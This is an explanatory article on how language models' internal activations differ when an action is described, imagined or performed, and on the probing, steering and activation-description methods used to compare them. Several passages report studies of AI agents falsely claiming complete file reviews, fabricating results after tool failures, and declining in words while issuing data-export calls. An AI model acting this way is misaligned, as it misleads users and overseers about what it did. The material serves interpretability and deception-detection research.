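# Described, Imagined and Performed Actions Inside Language Models

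## What describing, imagining and performing mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by repeatedly estimating which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. In this way it writes stories, answers questions and, where other software allows it, sends emails and edits files. A model can therefore read or write about someone doing something, such as sending an email, be told to imagine doing the same thing, or produce the output that gets it done. Researchers can record the numbers inside the model in each case and compare them, much as neuroscientists have compared doing, watching and imagining a movement in studies of mirror neurons and motor imagery.

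### From text to activations

A model handles text in *tokens*, which are common words or fragments of words. A file name such as `notes.txt` may take several. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each token, then passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. In each layer, an *attention* part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so the vector at the word "it" can include the information that "it" refers to the file. A *feed-forward* part then processes the vector at each position separately.

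Neither part replaces the vector. Both add to it, which is why the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series about the internals of transformers, pictures layers as reading from and writing to a running vector, the *residual stream*. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, one layer does this:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_{\ell}^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

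An *activation* is the vector a model computes at one layer for one token. Here $h_{\ell}$ is the residual stream at one position after layer $\ell$. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon, which has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each layer's activation, or about 131,000 numbers per token.

After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The program samples one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains the sampling step along with the rest of the arithmetic. The model computes activations for every token, including those it only reads. It uses the same layers with the same settings whether it is reading about a deleted file or about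 to delete one, so any difference between the two cases must be in the vectors.

Those settings, the *weights*, come from training, which has two broad stages. *Pretraining* adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting each next token in a huge, fixed collection of text. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) stresses that the model's outputs never come back to it as input during this stage, so it has no incentive to learn what they cause. A freshly pretrained model has processed many stories, manuals and logs in which files are deleted, but it has never deleted a file itself.

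Developers then train the model as an *assistant*. They format text as a conversation with labelled roles (system, user, assistant) and typically update the weights based only on the assistant's turns. Its developers trained OLMo-3, an open model with a saved copy from each stage, first to imitate sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with rewards for answers that a program can check. G. and Lindsey interpret the result as a shift from simulating characters towards enacting one of them.

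### Output, and the software around it

After all this training, the model still only outputs tokens. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the word *harness* for the program around the model that passes user input and tool results in and tokens out. In a chat window, the harness displays the tokens. In an *agent*, it also looks for *tool calls*, pieces of output in a set format that name a function and its inputs, and runs those functions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) studies a nearly minimal agent, an ordinary chat model that has a list of tools but no planner or memory and can answer in prose or with a structured call. In a robot, software turns the output into motor commands.

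A model learns whether its tool call worked only from what the harness returns, whereas a person who drags a file to the bin sees it vanish. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool fails, agents make up a value, or a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. This fabrication depends almost entirely on whether the returned message signals the failure, and agents that get a plain error message report it honestly.

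A *described action* is an act that appears in text the model reads or writes, attributed to anyone, but that nobody carries out. An *imagined action* is an act that a prompt asks the model to think about, suppose or plan, but that the model's output does not carry out. A *performed action* is an act the model carries out through its output, such as lying to a user, calling a tool or sending a command to a robot. "Performed" does not imply experience or intention in the human sense.

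### One file, five cases

Take the deletion of `notes.txt`.

| Case | What the model outputs | Who deletes | The file afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | "Maya deleted notes.txt." | Maya | Still there |
| False report | "I deleted notes.txt." | The model, supposedly | Still there |
| Request to imagine | Something unrelated, or nothing | The model, in supposition | Still there |
| Plan | "Next I will delete notes.txt." | The model, later | Still there for now |
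| Tool call | `delete_file("notes.txt")` | The model, through the harness | Gone |

All five rows involve the same weights, the same procedure for scoring and sampling each token, the file's name, and the idea of removing it. They differ in who acts, when, and whether anything happens to the disk.

In the story, Maya performs the deletion. If the model wrote the story, its own action was telling it. This distinction is needed all the time, because a model can do one thing while describing another.

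The false report replaces "Maya" with "I", but the deletion is still only described. The performed act is a false statement to the user. Agents often make such statements. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models by asking them to review sets of files and comparing their final answers with the record of their tool calls, which requires no guess about intent. In 67.9% of runs the agent had not opened every file, even though seeing a single line unique to a file counted as opening it. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a complete review.

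*Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, has separate error labels for an agent that claims an action that isn't in the record and for one that invents a state of the world, such as a file it never created. One output can combine a performed action with one that is only described. In a case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but the tool call that produced the email included no attachment.

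An honest agent also writes "I deleted notes.txt" after a successful call. The sentence is identical in both cases, and only the earlier text differs, because only the honest agent's conversation contains the call. That makes the pair attractive for experiments.

Imagining an action leaves less visible evidence than describing or performing it. Suppose the prompt tells the model to imagine deleting `notes.txt` while it copies out a sentence about the weather. Any trace of the deletion would be only in the model's activations. But the prompt contains the words "deleting notes.txt", and reading those words produces activations about deletion whether or not the model does anything that counts as imagining. In an experiment on imagined action, it is therefore difficult but necessary to distinguish the effects of imagining from those of reading the prompt.

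The plan also counts as imagined, even though the model writes it down, because writing it does not change the file. It is the case closest to a performed action, because the words of the plan stay in the text, later positions draw on them through attention, and the tool call may follow a line later.

Only the tool call removes the file, but the removal cannot explain the activations that produced the call, because they exist before the harness runs it. A model that represents the act as real must get this from its context, which includes the list of tools, the role it is writing in, and the results of earlier calls. This matters for interpreting the experiments, which seldom put real records at risk. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models mock tools and scored the calls each model attempted, whether or not anything later blocked them. If the context is identical,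 the activations that produce a call are the same whether the tool is mock or real.

### When saying is doing

Making a promise, unlike deleting a file, can be done just by saying something. In *John Austin on performative utterances*, a set of extracts from his book *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) calls an utterance *performative* when, in the right circumstances, to say it "is to do it". For example, someone who says "I bet you sixpence it will rain tomorrow" in those circumstances is making a bet rather than describing one. The speaker must be serious, and not joking or writing a poem.

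The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes two ways a speech act can go wrong. It *misfires* when nothing gets done, as when somebody with no authority over a ship tries to name it. It is an *abuse* when the act is done but falls short of what it should be, as with an insincere promise. The entry also separates the *content* of an utterance from its *force*, the kind of act it is. "You'll be more punctual in the future" may be a prediction, a command or a threat. Prompts also have force, and *How To Do Things With Prompts* (2026) treats them as performatives through which users seek a response. "Delete notes.txt" and "imagine deleting notes.txt" share most of their content but are requests for very different things.

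A model that can only write can therefore still perform some acts. If a user asks for a harmful recipe and the model writes that it won't provide one, and provides none, it has refused. If it tells the user something false as though it were true, it has lied without any software having to execute its output. It can also make a promise by writing one, though it may have no way to act later to keep it. If a character in a story says the same words, the model has only described a refusal, lie or promise.

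Models show some grasp of this difference when they judge other speakers. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) used sentences like "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that", which sound absurd as sincere statements. They asked twelve models whether a speaker, Robin, made sense when she asserted the sentence, and when she read its first half aloud from a worksheet and added the rest as her own comment. Reading aloud raised acceptance by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned first and 40 when they did not, compared with 6 and 15 points for an ordinary coherent sentence. However, the models were judging described actions in both conditions, and their written reasoning suggests that they were recalling a known rule about such sentences more than working out what Robin believed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what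 happens when the model itself is the speaker.

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can assert anything. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) considers whether machines could meet the requirements of theories that define assertion by the norms that govern it, or by a commitment to withdraw the claim if it proves untrue. *The Polite Liar* (2025) discusses a model that announces a meeting time without access to a calendar, and holds that the model performs an assertion without the grounds an assertion requires. *In conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) advises that conversational agents mostly avoid performatives, since they lack the authority to bring about the changes that performatives declare. Comparing activations doesn't require settling this dispute, only that a user receives a false statement as information in one condition and as a line of fiction in the other.

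Deletion works differently, because writing "I hereby delete notes.txt" does not delete the file. A tool call is also only a string of tokens, but it does delete the file, because of a convention built into the harness. The encyclopedia recounts a relevant argument. Donald Davidson held that no special sign could guarantee that a speaker is asserting something, because every actor and storyteller would start using it. R. M. Hare replied that a society could have a convention under which certain words count as the act even on stage. A harness has roughly the kind of convention Hare described. Unless somebody has added a check, it runs any call in the right format, so a deletion call that a model emits during a role-playing game still deletes the file. Unlike a claim, a deletion also generally can't be retracted if there is no backup.

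A model with tools can say one thing and do another in the same reply. Cartagena and Teixeira describe a model that answered a request for clinical data by citing data protection protocols while it called the tools to query and export the data. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), smaller open models declined in words after they had already issued the tool call. Those words would have been a refusal in a plain chat, but alongside a tool call they are closer to a false description of what the model is doing.

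### Three possible answers

The model may use the same pattern of activations for deleting a file in all five cases, whether Maya deletes it, the model plans to delete it, or the model sends the tool call. This is plausible because the model learned about deletion in pretraining from text about other people, and it could reuse what it learned for its own actions. A detector fitted on stories would then work on tool calls, and altering the pattern would affect both.

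The representations might instead be separate, if training as an assistant builds mechanisms for acting that share little with those the model uses to follow a story. G. and Lindsey found a similar separation in how a model represents its uncertainty about the next token. Its activations track this uncertainty along nearly perpendicular directions depending on whether the model itself or another model wrote the assistant's turns. But uncertainty is not an action, and pushing activations along those directions barely changed how uncertain the model's predictions were, so the result only makes separation conceivable for actions.

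A compromise is shared content with an added mark. Li and colleagues write the activation for a message as

$$h \approx c + \mathbf{1}[\text{own role}]\,u + \varepsilon$$

where $c$ is the content, $u$ is an offset present only when the message belongs to the model's own role, and $\varepsilon$ is everything else. For actions this mark would not be enough. The false report and the tool call both come from the model, and only one of them removes the file. The formula would need another term, say $v$, present when the output carries out the act it is about. Li and colleagues varied only the role of a message, so their experiment cannot show whether any model has a $v$.

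Early evidence from refusals does not favour either extreme. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models keep much of their information about whether a request is harmful when tools are introduced, but refuse at a different threshold. Much of the change appears as soon as a tool is available, before any instruction to use it. Gupta and colleagues found that the signal associated with refusal in text was weaker with tools in four of five models. This looks like shared content, though it could mean an added mark or only that later layers use the same content differently. The answer may well differ between lying, which is done with words alone, and deleting a file.

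## How overlap between two conditions is measured

To test whether a model has the same pattern of activations when it lies to a user as when it reads about a lying character, researchers compare its activations on the two kinds of text. They have about half a dozen ways of doing this, which can give very different results on the same data because each leaves out something different.

Most of these methods rely on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that a high-level concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch formalise it using counterfactual pairs, roughly two texts that differ only in the concept. They connect two uses of these directions: measuring a concept with a linear probe and controlling the model by changing its activations. They report finding such directions in LLaMA-2.

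### Testing a probe on the other condition

A linear probe gives each activation a score, $s(h) = w \cdot h$, by multiplying each number in the activation by a weight and adding up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that, for example, described lies score higher than described honest statements. They then apply the same weights to performed lies and performed honest statements. The usual measure of success is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores higher than a randomly chosen honest statement, with a tie counting as half:

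$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{lie}} > s_{\text{honest}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{lie}} = s_{\text{honest}})$$

A probe that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

Take an invented model with only three numbers in each activation. A described lie shifts the average activation by $\delta_D = (1, 0, 0)$ compared with a described honest statement, and a performed lie shifts it by $\delta_P = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ compared with a performed honest one. Both shifts have length 1. Around these averages there is independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. The cosine between the shifts is

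$$\cos(\delta_D, \delta_P) = \frac{\delta_D \cdot \delta_P}{\lVert\delta_D\rVert\,\lVert\delta_P\rVert} = 0.6$$

With enough data, the best linear probe for described lies uses only the first number. That number differs by 1 on average between lies and honest statements, and the difference between two noisy scores has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. The AUROC is therefore $\Phi(1/0.71) \approx 0.92$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For performed lies, the average difference in the first number is 0.6, so the same probe has an AUROC of $\Phi(0.6/0.71) \approx 0.80$.

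Good transfer shows that described and performed lies have something in common along the probe's direction, not that they are represented in the same way. Here the probe reaches an AUROC of 0.80 on a condition it was not trained on, even though most of the performed shift is in the third number, which described lies do not affect and the probe does not use. Less noise would raise the score without making the two shifts any more similar. With a standard deviation of 0.2, the AUROC would be 0.98 and the cosine would still be 0.6.

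The conditions may also differ by a constant amount unrelated to lying, perhaps because performed statements are always in the assistant's turn. Suppose this difference adds 1 to the first number of every performed activation, or subtracts 1 from it. Suppose also that researchers flag any activation whose first number is above 0.5, halfway between the described lies and the described honest statements.

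| Test set | Lies flagged | Honest statements flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described | 84% | 16% | 0.92 |
| Performed, no offset | 58% | 16% | 0.80 |
| Performed, offset +1 | 99% | 84% | 0.80 |
| Performed, offset −1 | 4% | 0.1% | 0.80 |

The offset shifts every performed score by the same amount, so the threshold no longer works, but the order of the scores and therefore the AUROC stay the same. The threshold failure matters to anyone who wants a working lie detector. The AUROC is more useful for comparing representations, but the offset is also a finding and should be reported separately in the results.

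Neuroscientists have a version of this test called *cross-condition generalisation performance*. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, applied it to language models playing a small game. The model sees a made-up word such as "baf", answers left or right, and gets a reward. From time to time, all the correct answers swap without warning. A model that has worked out the hidden rule can, after a single mistake, correctly answer words it has not seen since the swap. Zeng and Wang sorted the activations into eight conditions by hidden context, response and outcome, and measured how well a distinction learned in some conditions carried over to others. They did this for all 35 ways of dividing the eight conditions into two groups of four. Most of these divisions have no meaningful interpretation, so they show roughly how much transfer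 to expect from an arbitrary distinction. In sessions where a model inferred the rule, its activations had a more abstract, transferable structure.

### Comparing directions, patterns and features

Researchers can also calculate the cosine without training a probe. They subtract the average activation for honest statements from the average for lies, separately in each condition, and take the cosine between the two differences. A cosine near 1 means that lying shifts activations in nearly the same direction in both conditions, though perhaps by different amounts. *Parallelism scores* work in much the same way. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) defines its score as the cosine between the offsets from one concept to another in two conditions, averaged over pairs of concepts.

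A low cosine is harder to interpret, because noise adds up across the thousands of numbers in a real activation. Suppose the invented model had 4,096 numbers, all equally noisy, and researchers averaged 100 texts in each group. The squared length of the error in each estimated shift would be about $4096 \times 2 \times 0.25 / 100 \approx 20$, compared with 1 for the true shift. The expected cosine would fall from 0.6 to about 0.03, and researchers could wrongly conclude that the directions were nearly perpendicular. They can correct for this by estimating the same shift twice from separate texts. Two estimates of $\delta_D$ would have a cosine of only about 0.05, and dividing 0.03 by 0.05 gives 0.6 again. Noise in real models isn't spread this evenly, so the size of the drop will vary, but a low cosine means little without this same-shift comparison.

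*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares whole patterns of similarity. It needs matched pairs, such as the same lie told by a character and by the model. Researchers put the described activations in the rows of a matrix $X$ and their partners in the rows of $Y$, subtract the average from each column, and calculate

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

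where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A high value means that texts with similar activations in one condition have partners with similar activations in the other. But rotating either set of activations doesn't change the result. In the invented model with no noise, CKA is exactly 1, and it would still be 1 if the two shifts were perpendicular and no probe transferred at all. With independent noise in the two conditions it is one sixth, again whatever the angle. CKA is thus the wrong tool for deciding whether two conditions share a direction. It can also be high merely because both members of each pair mention the same people and objects.

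An act may take up several directions, for example if lies about money and lies about health produce different shifts. Researchers can then find $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1 for each condition, put them in the columns of $Q_D$ and $Q_P$, and measure the *principal angles* between the two subspaces:

$$\cos\theta_i = \sigma_i(Q_D^\top Q_P)$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value, so the smallest angle belongs to the best-matched pair of directions. For the invented model, $k$ is 1 and the angle is 53°. Larger subspaces overlap more by chance. For random subspaces, the average squared cosine is $k$ divided by the number of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.2% at $k = 10$ and 24% at $k = 1000$.

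A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few directions out of a large learned dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant and most of the strengths $f_i(h)$ are zero. If $A_D$ and $A_P$ are the sets of features that an act switches on in each condition, a simple measure of overlap is $|A_D \cap A_P| / |A_D \cup A_P|$. Such features often have recognisable meanings, which is an advantage over an angle alone, but the overlap depends on the dictionary, even when the dictionaries being compared all rebuild the shifts perfectly. If the dictionary for the invented model contains $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$, described lies use one feature and performed lies use both, so the overlap is one half. If it contains $(1,0,0)$ and $(0.6,0,0.8)$, each kind of lie has its own feature and the overlap is zero.

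### Information that is present and information the model uses

None of these measures shows that the information affects what the model does. Suppose later layers of the invented model use only the third number to compute the next word. A probe for described lies, which reads only the first number, would still score 0.80 on performed lies, but changing that number would not affect the output. In a real example, G. and Lindsey's directions for uncertainty barely affected the model's predictions.

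The same distinction appears in a failure of *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes oracles that stop reporting a particular concept after further training. A linear probe can still find the concept inside the oracle, and disabling some of the oracle's middle-to-late layers restores the correct answers, so the oracle had the information but failed to turn it into the right word.

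Steering tests whether a model uses a direction by adding it to the activations while the model runs, $h' = h + \alpha\hat{\delta}$, where $\hat{\delta}$ has length 1 and $\alpha$ sets the strength. To test for overlap, researchers would take the direction from stories about liars, add it while the model answers a user, and check whether the model lies more often. They would also need to try the direction from performed lies, and random directions of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction can disturb the output. Even a clear success would show only that later layers respond to the direction when researchers add it, perhaps at a strength that never occurs naturally.

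Patching avoids that problem by copying an activation from a real run, such as one in which the model lies, into another run in which it would have been honest. If $m$ is the probability of the false answer, the share of the effect that the patch transfers is

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{honest}}}{m_{\text{lying}} - m_{\text{honest}}}$$

A full patch also copies the topic, the format and everything else in the activation. Researchers can instead copy only the component along the direction of interest, $\hat{\delta}$, using $h' = h + (\hat{\delta}\cdot h_{\text{source}} - \hat{\delta}\cdot h)\,\hat{\delta}$. If nothing changes, the model may not be using that component, or there may be another copy of it at a different position or layer.

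Researchers can also intervene during training. Zeng and Wang pushed the higher layers of models towards the geometry seen in successful sessions, and sessions with generalisable inference became 2.7 times as common. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation that the geometry matters, though further training can also change other things in a model.

### A two-by-two design

Researchers need honest statements as well as lies in both the described and performed conditions, because described lies differ from performed lies in much more than whether the lie is real. For example, if the text establishes that a shipment contains 40 boxes, an honest statement would give that number, while a lie would give a different one.

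| | No lie | Lie |
|---|---|---|
| Described | Maya tells a customer that there are 40 boxes | Maya tells a customer that there are 60 boxes |
| Performed | The model tells its user that there are 40 boxes | The model tells its user that there are 60 boxes |

In half the items the true number should be 60, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting the number. Let $A$ be 1 when there is a lie and $P$ be 1 when the statement is performed, with 0 otherwise. An activation is then roughly

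$$h \approx c + A\,\delta_D + P\,u + A P\,v + \varepsilon$$

where $c$ is again content, $v$ the mark of an act carried out and $\varepsilon$ noise, while $u$ is now a constant offset for all performed statements, honest or not. The row for described statements gives $\delta_D$, the row for performed ones gives $\delta_D + v$, and the difference between them is $v$. In the invented model $v = (-0.4, 0, 0.8)$, with a length of 0.89. That is nearly as long as the shift for lying itself, despite the good transfer score.

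Leaving out cells mixes these terms together. Comparing only the two kinds of lie gives $u + v$, with no way to separate $u$ from $v$. Comparing performed lies with described honest statements is worse, because with the offset of +1, the probe for described lies would reach an AUROC of 0.99 even though much of what it detects is the offset.

The design also assumes that nothing else changes along with the rows and columns. At least five things usually do.

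| What may differ | How it misleads | A control |
|---|---|---|
| The act's name in the text | A probe detects the word "delete" and seems to transfer | Name the act when it doesn't happen: "Maya decided not to delete it" |
| Grammatical person | Stories have "she" and the model's own reports have "I" | Add stories in the first person |
| Speaker role | The story is in the user's message and the lie in the assistant's | Have the assistant write the story |
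| Token position | Performed acts come later in a conversation | Record the same word at similar positions |
| Who generated the text | People wrote the stories and the model wrote the lies | Have the model write both |

Role and position are substantial confounds. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which tokens' activations would yield a written description mentioning a threat, such as a hidden instruction or a lie. A simple model using only each token's position and role in the chat outperformed the best single signal from the language model's own computation in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and language model. Any probe for performed acts should have to outperform a similar baseline.

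The effect of authorship is harder to isolate. Torrielli and colleagues also compared tokens inside one user message, partly written by an attacker. The attacker's part produced descriptions of the threat 13 to 66 times more often than the rest. The two parts differed in content as well as authorship, because the attacker had written an instruction and the surrounding text was data, although Torrielli and colleagues argue that only authorship varied. A cleaner test would replay the same words once as the model's own output and once as a prefill from somebody else, but something earlier in the context would have to reveal the author, because identical inputs produce identical activations.

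Some of these differences cannot be removed, because a model can only lie to a user in its own output. The most useful comparison is therefore between the model's lies and first-person fiction that it writes in the assistant's turn. The fiction only describes a lie, but it has the same role, grammar and author as the performed lie.

### A test case: the word "glint"

In *When Models Examine Themselves*, Dadfar (2026) prompted Llama 3.1-8B either to examine its own processing and report any "glints", meaning moments of recognition or activation, or to describe sunrise over a lake, including how light glints off the water. Dadfar generated ten texts from each prompt and compared the last-layer activations wherever the model had written "glint". The average cosine similarity was 0.96 among the self-referential uses and 0.97 among the descriptive ones, but only 0.53 between the two groups. Dadfar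 concludes that the model processes the word through different pathways when it examines itself and when it describes something external.

The comparison controls for the token, which is the same in both contexts, and for the author, since the model wrote both sets of texts in reply to a user. However, the word has a different sense in each prompt, and is a noun in one and a verb in the other. The topic, format and neighbouring words also differ. Attention brings information about all of these into the activation, so we should expect activations to differ between contexts whether or not self-reference has a special role.

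Suppose that each activation has length 1 and is the sum of three perpendicular parts: one common to every "glint", one common to all the texts from a single prompt, and one unique to each occurrence. If their squared lengths are 0.53, 0.435 and 0.035, the similarity is 0.965 for two texts from the same prompt and 0.53 for texts from different prompts. These are essentially Dadfar's numbers, and the calculation doesn't assume that the prompt-specific part has anything to do with the self. It could be about lakes. Since each condition had a single prompt, the high similarity within groups mainly shows that ten replies to the same request resemble one another. Comparing glints on a lake with glints on jewellery would have shown how far apart two ordinary contexts are.

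Using the last layer makes this more of a problem because that layer feeds directly into the prediction of the next token, and the word after "glint" is likely to differ between a report on processing and a description of water. Zeng and Wang excluded the first and last layers of their models to reduce this kind of influence.

Dadfar also used the difference between the two group averages as a direction, which separated 20 new introspective prompts from 20 others almost completely. But the groups also differed in subject, with introspective prompts such as "What are you?" and others about topics such as freezing water. The one non-introspective prompt in the overlap was about CPU architecture and often used the word "processing", which suggests that the direction at least partly reflects vocabulary. Adding the direction to the 8B model's activations raised the rate of introspective words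 from 11.2 to 14.1 per 1,000 characters but produced almost none in recipes or code, so it does influence the output. However, a direction for introspective vocabulary could have the same effect. Dadfar also took the direction from the last layer but added it at layer 2 of 32, where it may not represent the same thing.

A further test used more varied contexts. In 50 self-examinations by a larger Llama model, the number of words like "loop" correlated at 0.44 with how similar the overall size of the activations was from one token to the next. In 25 texts about roller coasters, knitting and other loops, the correlation was 0.05. The difference suggests that the relationship is specific to self-examination, but with samples this small, a standard test for a difference between two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.10. A stronger experiment would have the model report "glints" in another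 program's processing, keeping the format and meaning the same and changing only whose processing it describes.

### Can models put activations into words?

Language models can also translate activations into ordinary sentences, which seems to make the other methods unnecessary. If the translation for a story mentions a fictional liar and the translation for a reply mentions deceiving the user, there is little left to calculate. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, insert activations into a fine-tuned copy of the model and ask it questions about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. One writes a description $z$ of an activation $h$, and the other, $R$, tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training reduces the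 average error,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z)\rVert^2$$

The dispute is over whether the descriptions contain anything that a reader of the original text wouldn't have known. Activations hold a lot of information about their input, so the translator could recover the text (*text inversion*) and base its descriptions on that. It could also answer from its own general knowledge.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) supports both suspicions. On a common test of factual questions, an ordinary Llama model that received only the text and a trained translator with access to the activations each answered 64% correctly. The researchers then taught a model invented attributes of invented people, which the translators had never encountered, and the translators recovered none of them. When the researchers taught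 these facts only to the translator, it gave correct answers when applied to a model that had never learned them.

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* contains the test closest to a comparison of described and performed acts. The test used 54 neutral fragments, such as "That means we only need to", from a model's attempts at problems that either were complete or lacked a necessary fact. The fragments had the same wording for both kinds of problem, but the model's situation differed. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified the missing fact. It was better at detecting slight steering before the text changed, so it was not wholly insensitive to activations. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends that every such study also run the oracle without activations.

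Other evidence suggests that text inversion isn't the full explanation. Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with invented people, shuffling ordinary attributes among them, and gave the model only a person's name. Their oracles recovered about 14% of the facts in open models, compared with about 5% without the training, and 35% in Claude Haiku 3.5. Torrielli and colleagues found a clearer case in models separately trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. They ran the same text, which did not contain the secret word, through three versions of each model, each with a different secret. The descriptions named the right secret at 12–25% of token positions and another version's secret at no more than 2.8%. Text inversion can't explain why the answers differed between versions, since the text was the same. The secrets may be easier to recover than biographical facts because those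 models were trained to steer conversations towards them, whereas a name alone may not bring a person's favourite food into the activations.

A description of a model's activations can reveal information that is in the text but that the model doesn't report when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) had Qwen3-8B infer a blogger's age group, a book's period and an essay writer's native language. Qwen was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its activations than when given the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, was far more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text did contain the clues. Qwen's activations encoded them even when its answers didn't reflect them. In another test, a broken tool led Qwen to invent a result, and descriptions of the activations in that passage included phrases such as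 "mock license records". Qwen performed this fabrication, but Bazzani and Mossing had no story about a fabrication to compare it with. The scores also varied too much between training runs for them to compare versions of the method.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the content of a description affects what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyming couplet with "rabbit", they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, converted both descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model switched rhymes about half the time. This is evidence that the model uses the described plan as well as representing it, but it comes from one plan in one poem. They also report that descriptions often get the theme right but the details wrong.

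A comparison of described and performed acts would depend on details. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, used the rebuilding model to judge whether descriptions matched activations. The right description was judged a better match than descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was a fluent description with one false claim, the right one was chosen only 60.2% of the time in 35 trials, which is within two standard errors of chance. Those false claims were about the conversation itself, so anyone could check them. The difference between the model telling a lie and narrating one may also come down to a single claim, but that claim is about the model's own processing, which Denamganaï did not test.

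## How concepts taken from stories shape what the model does

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used steering to test for overlap with emotions. They took directions from stories about desperate, calm or loving characters and added them to Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it chose between tasks, wrote code and answered users. The test compares a character's described state with what the model does when researchers strengthen or weaken the pattern for that state. This comparison is a little indirect because an emotion isn't an action, but it is still the best evidence so far that a model uses some of the same content to follow a character and to act.

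### From stories to vectors

The researchers started with 171 words for emotions, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 short stories on each of 100 topics, such as an employee who has to train a replacement, for a total of about 205,000 stories. The researchers told it not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, bodily sensations, dialogue and circumstances. In one "desperate" story, a man whose rent cheque has bounced takes his games console to a pawn shop.

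The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream over all tokens from the 50th onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They averaged again over the 1,200 stories for each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions, which removes whatever the texts share simply because they are stories. Finally, they recorded activations on dialogues without any emotional content, found the main directions in which these vary (enough to explain half the variance), and removed those directions from every vector. If $\bar{h}_e$ is the average activation for emotion $e$ and the columns of $U$ are the neutral directions, the result is

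$$v_e = (I - UU^\top)\left(\bar{h}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\bar{h}_{e'}\right)$$

Most of the experiments use vectors from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

Banning the emotion words removes one confound, but the "desperate" stories will still mention things like unpaid bills and shaking hands more often than other stories do. A better check keeps the words nearly constant. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. When the dose changes from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" vector becomes more active in the later layers, most of all just before the model's reply. The early layers show no clear difference. Since the user is cheerful in both versions, the vector can't simply be detecting frightened language.

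### Preferences

To test whether the vectors influence anything, Sofroniew and colleagues first asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, presenting each pair in both orders. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings scored 583. Scores tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower for those that activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

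The researchers then added one vector at a time to the words describing half of the activities and repeated the comparisons. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, this means the model would choose an activity over a previously equal alternative about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 vectors, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with how well its natural activation had predicted the model's preferences. This correlation would be unexpected if adding vectors merely disrupted the model.

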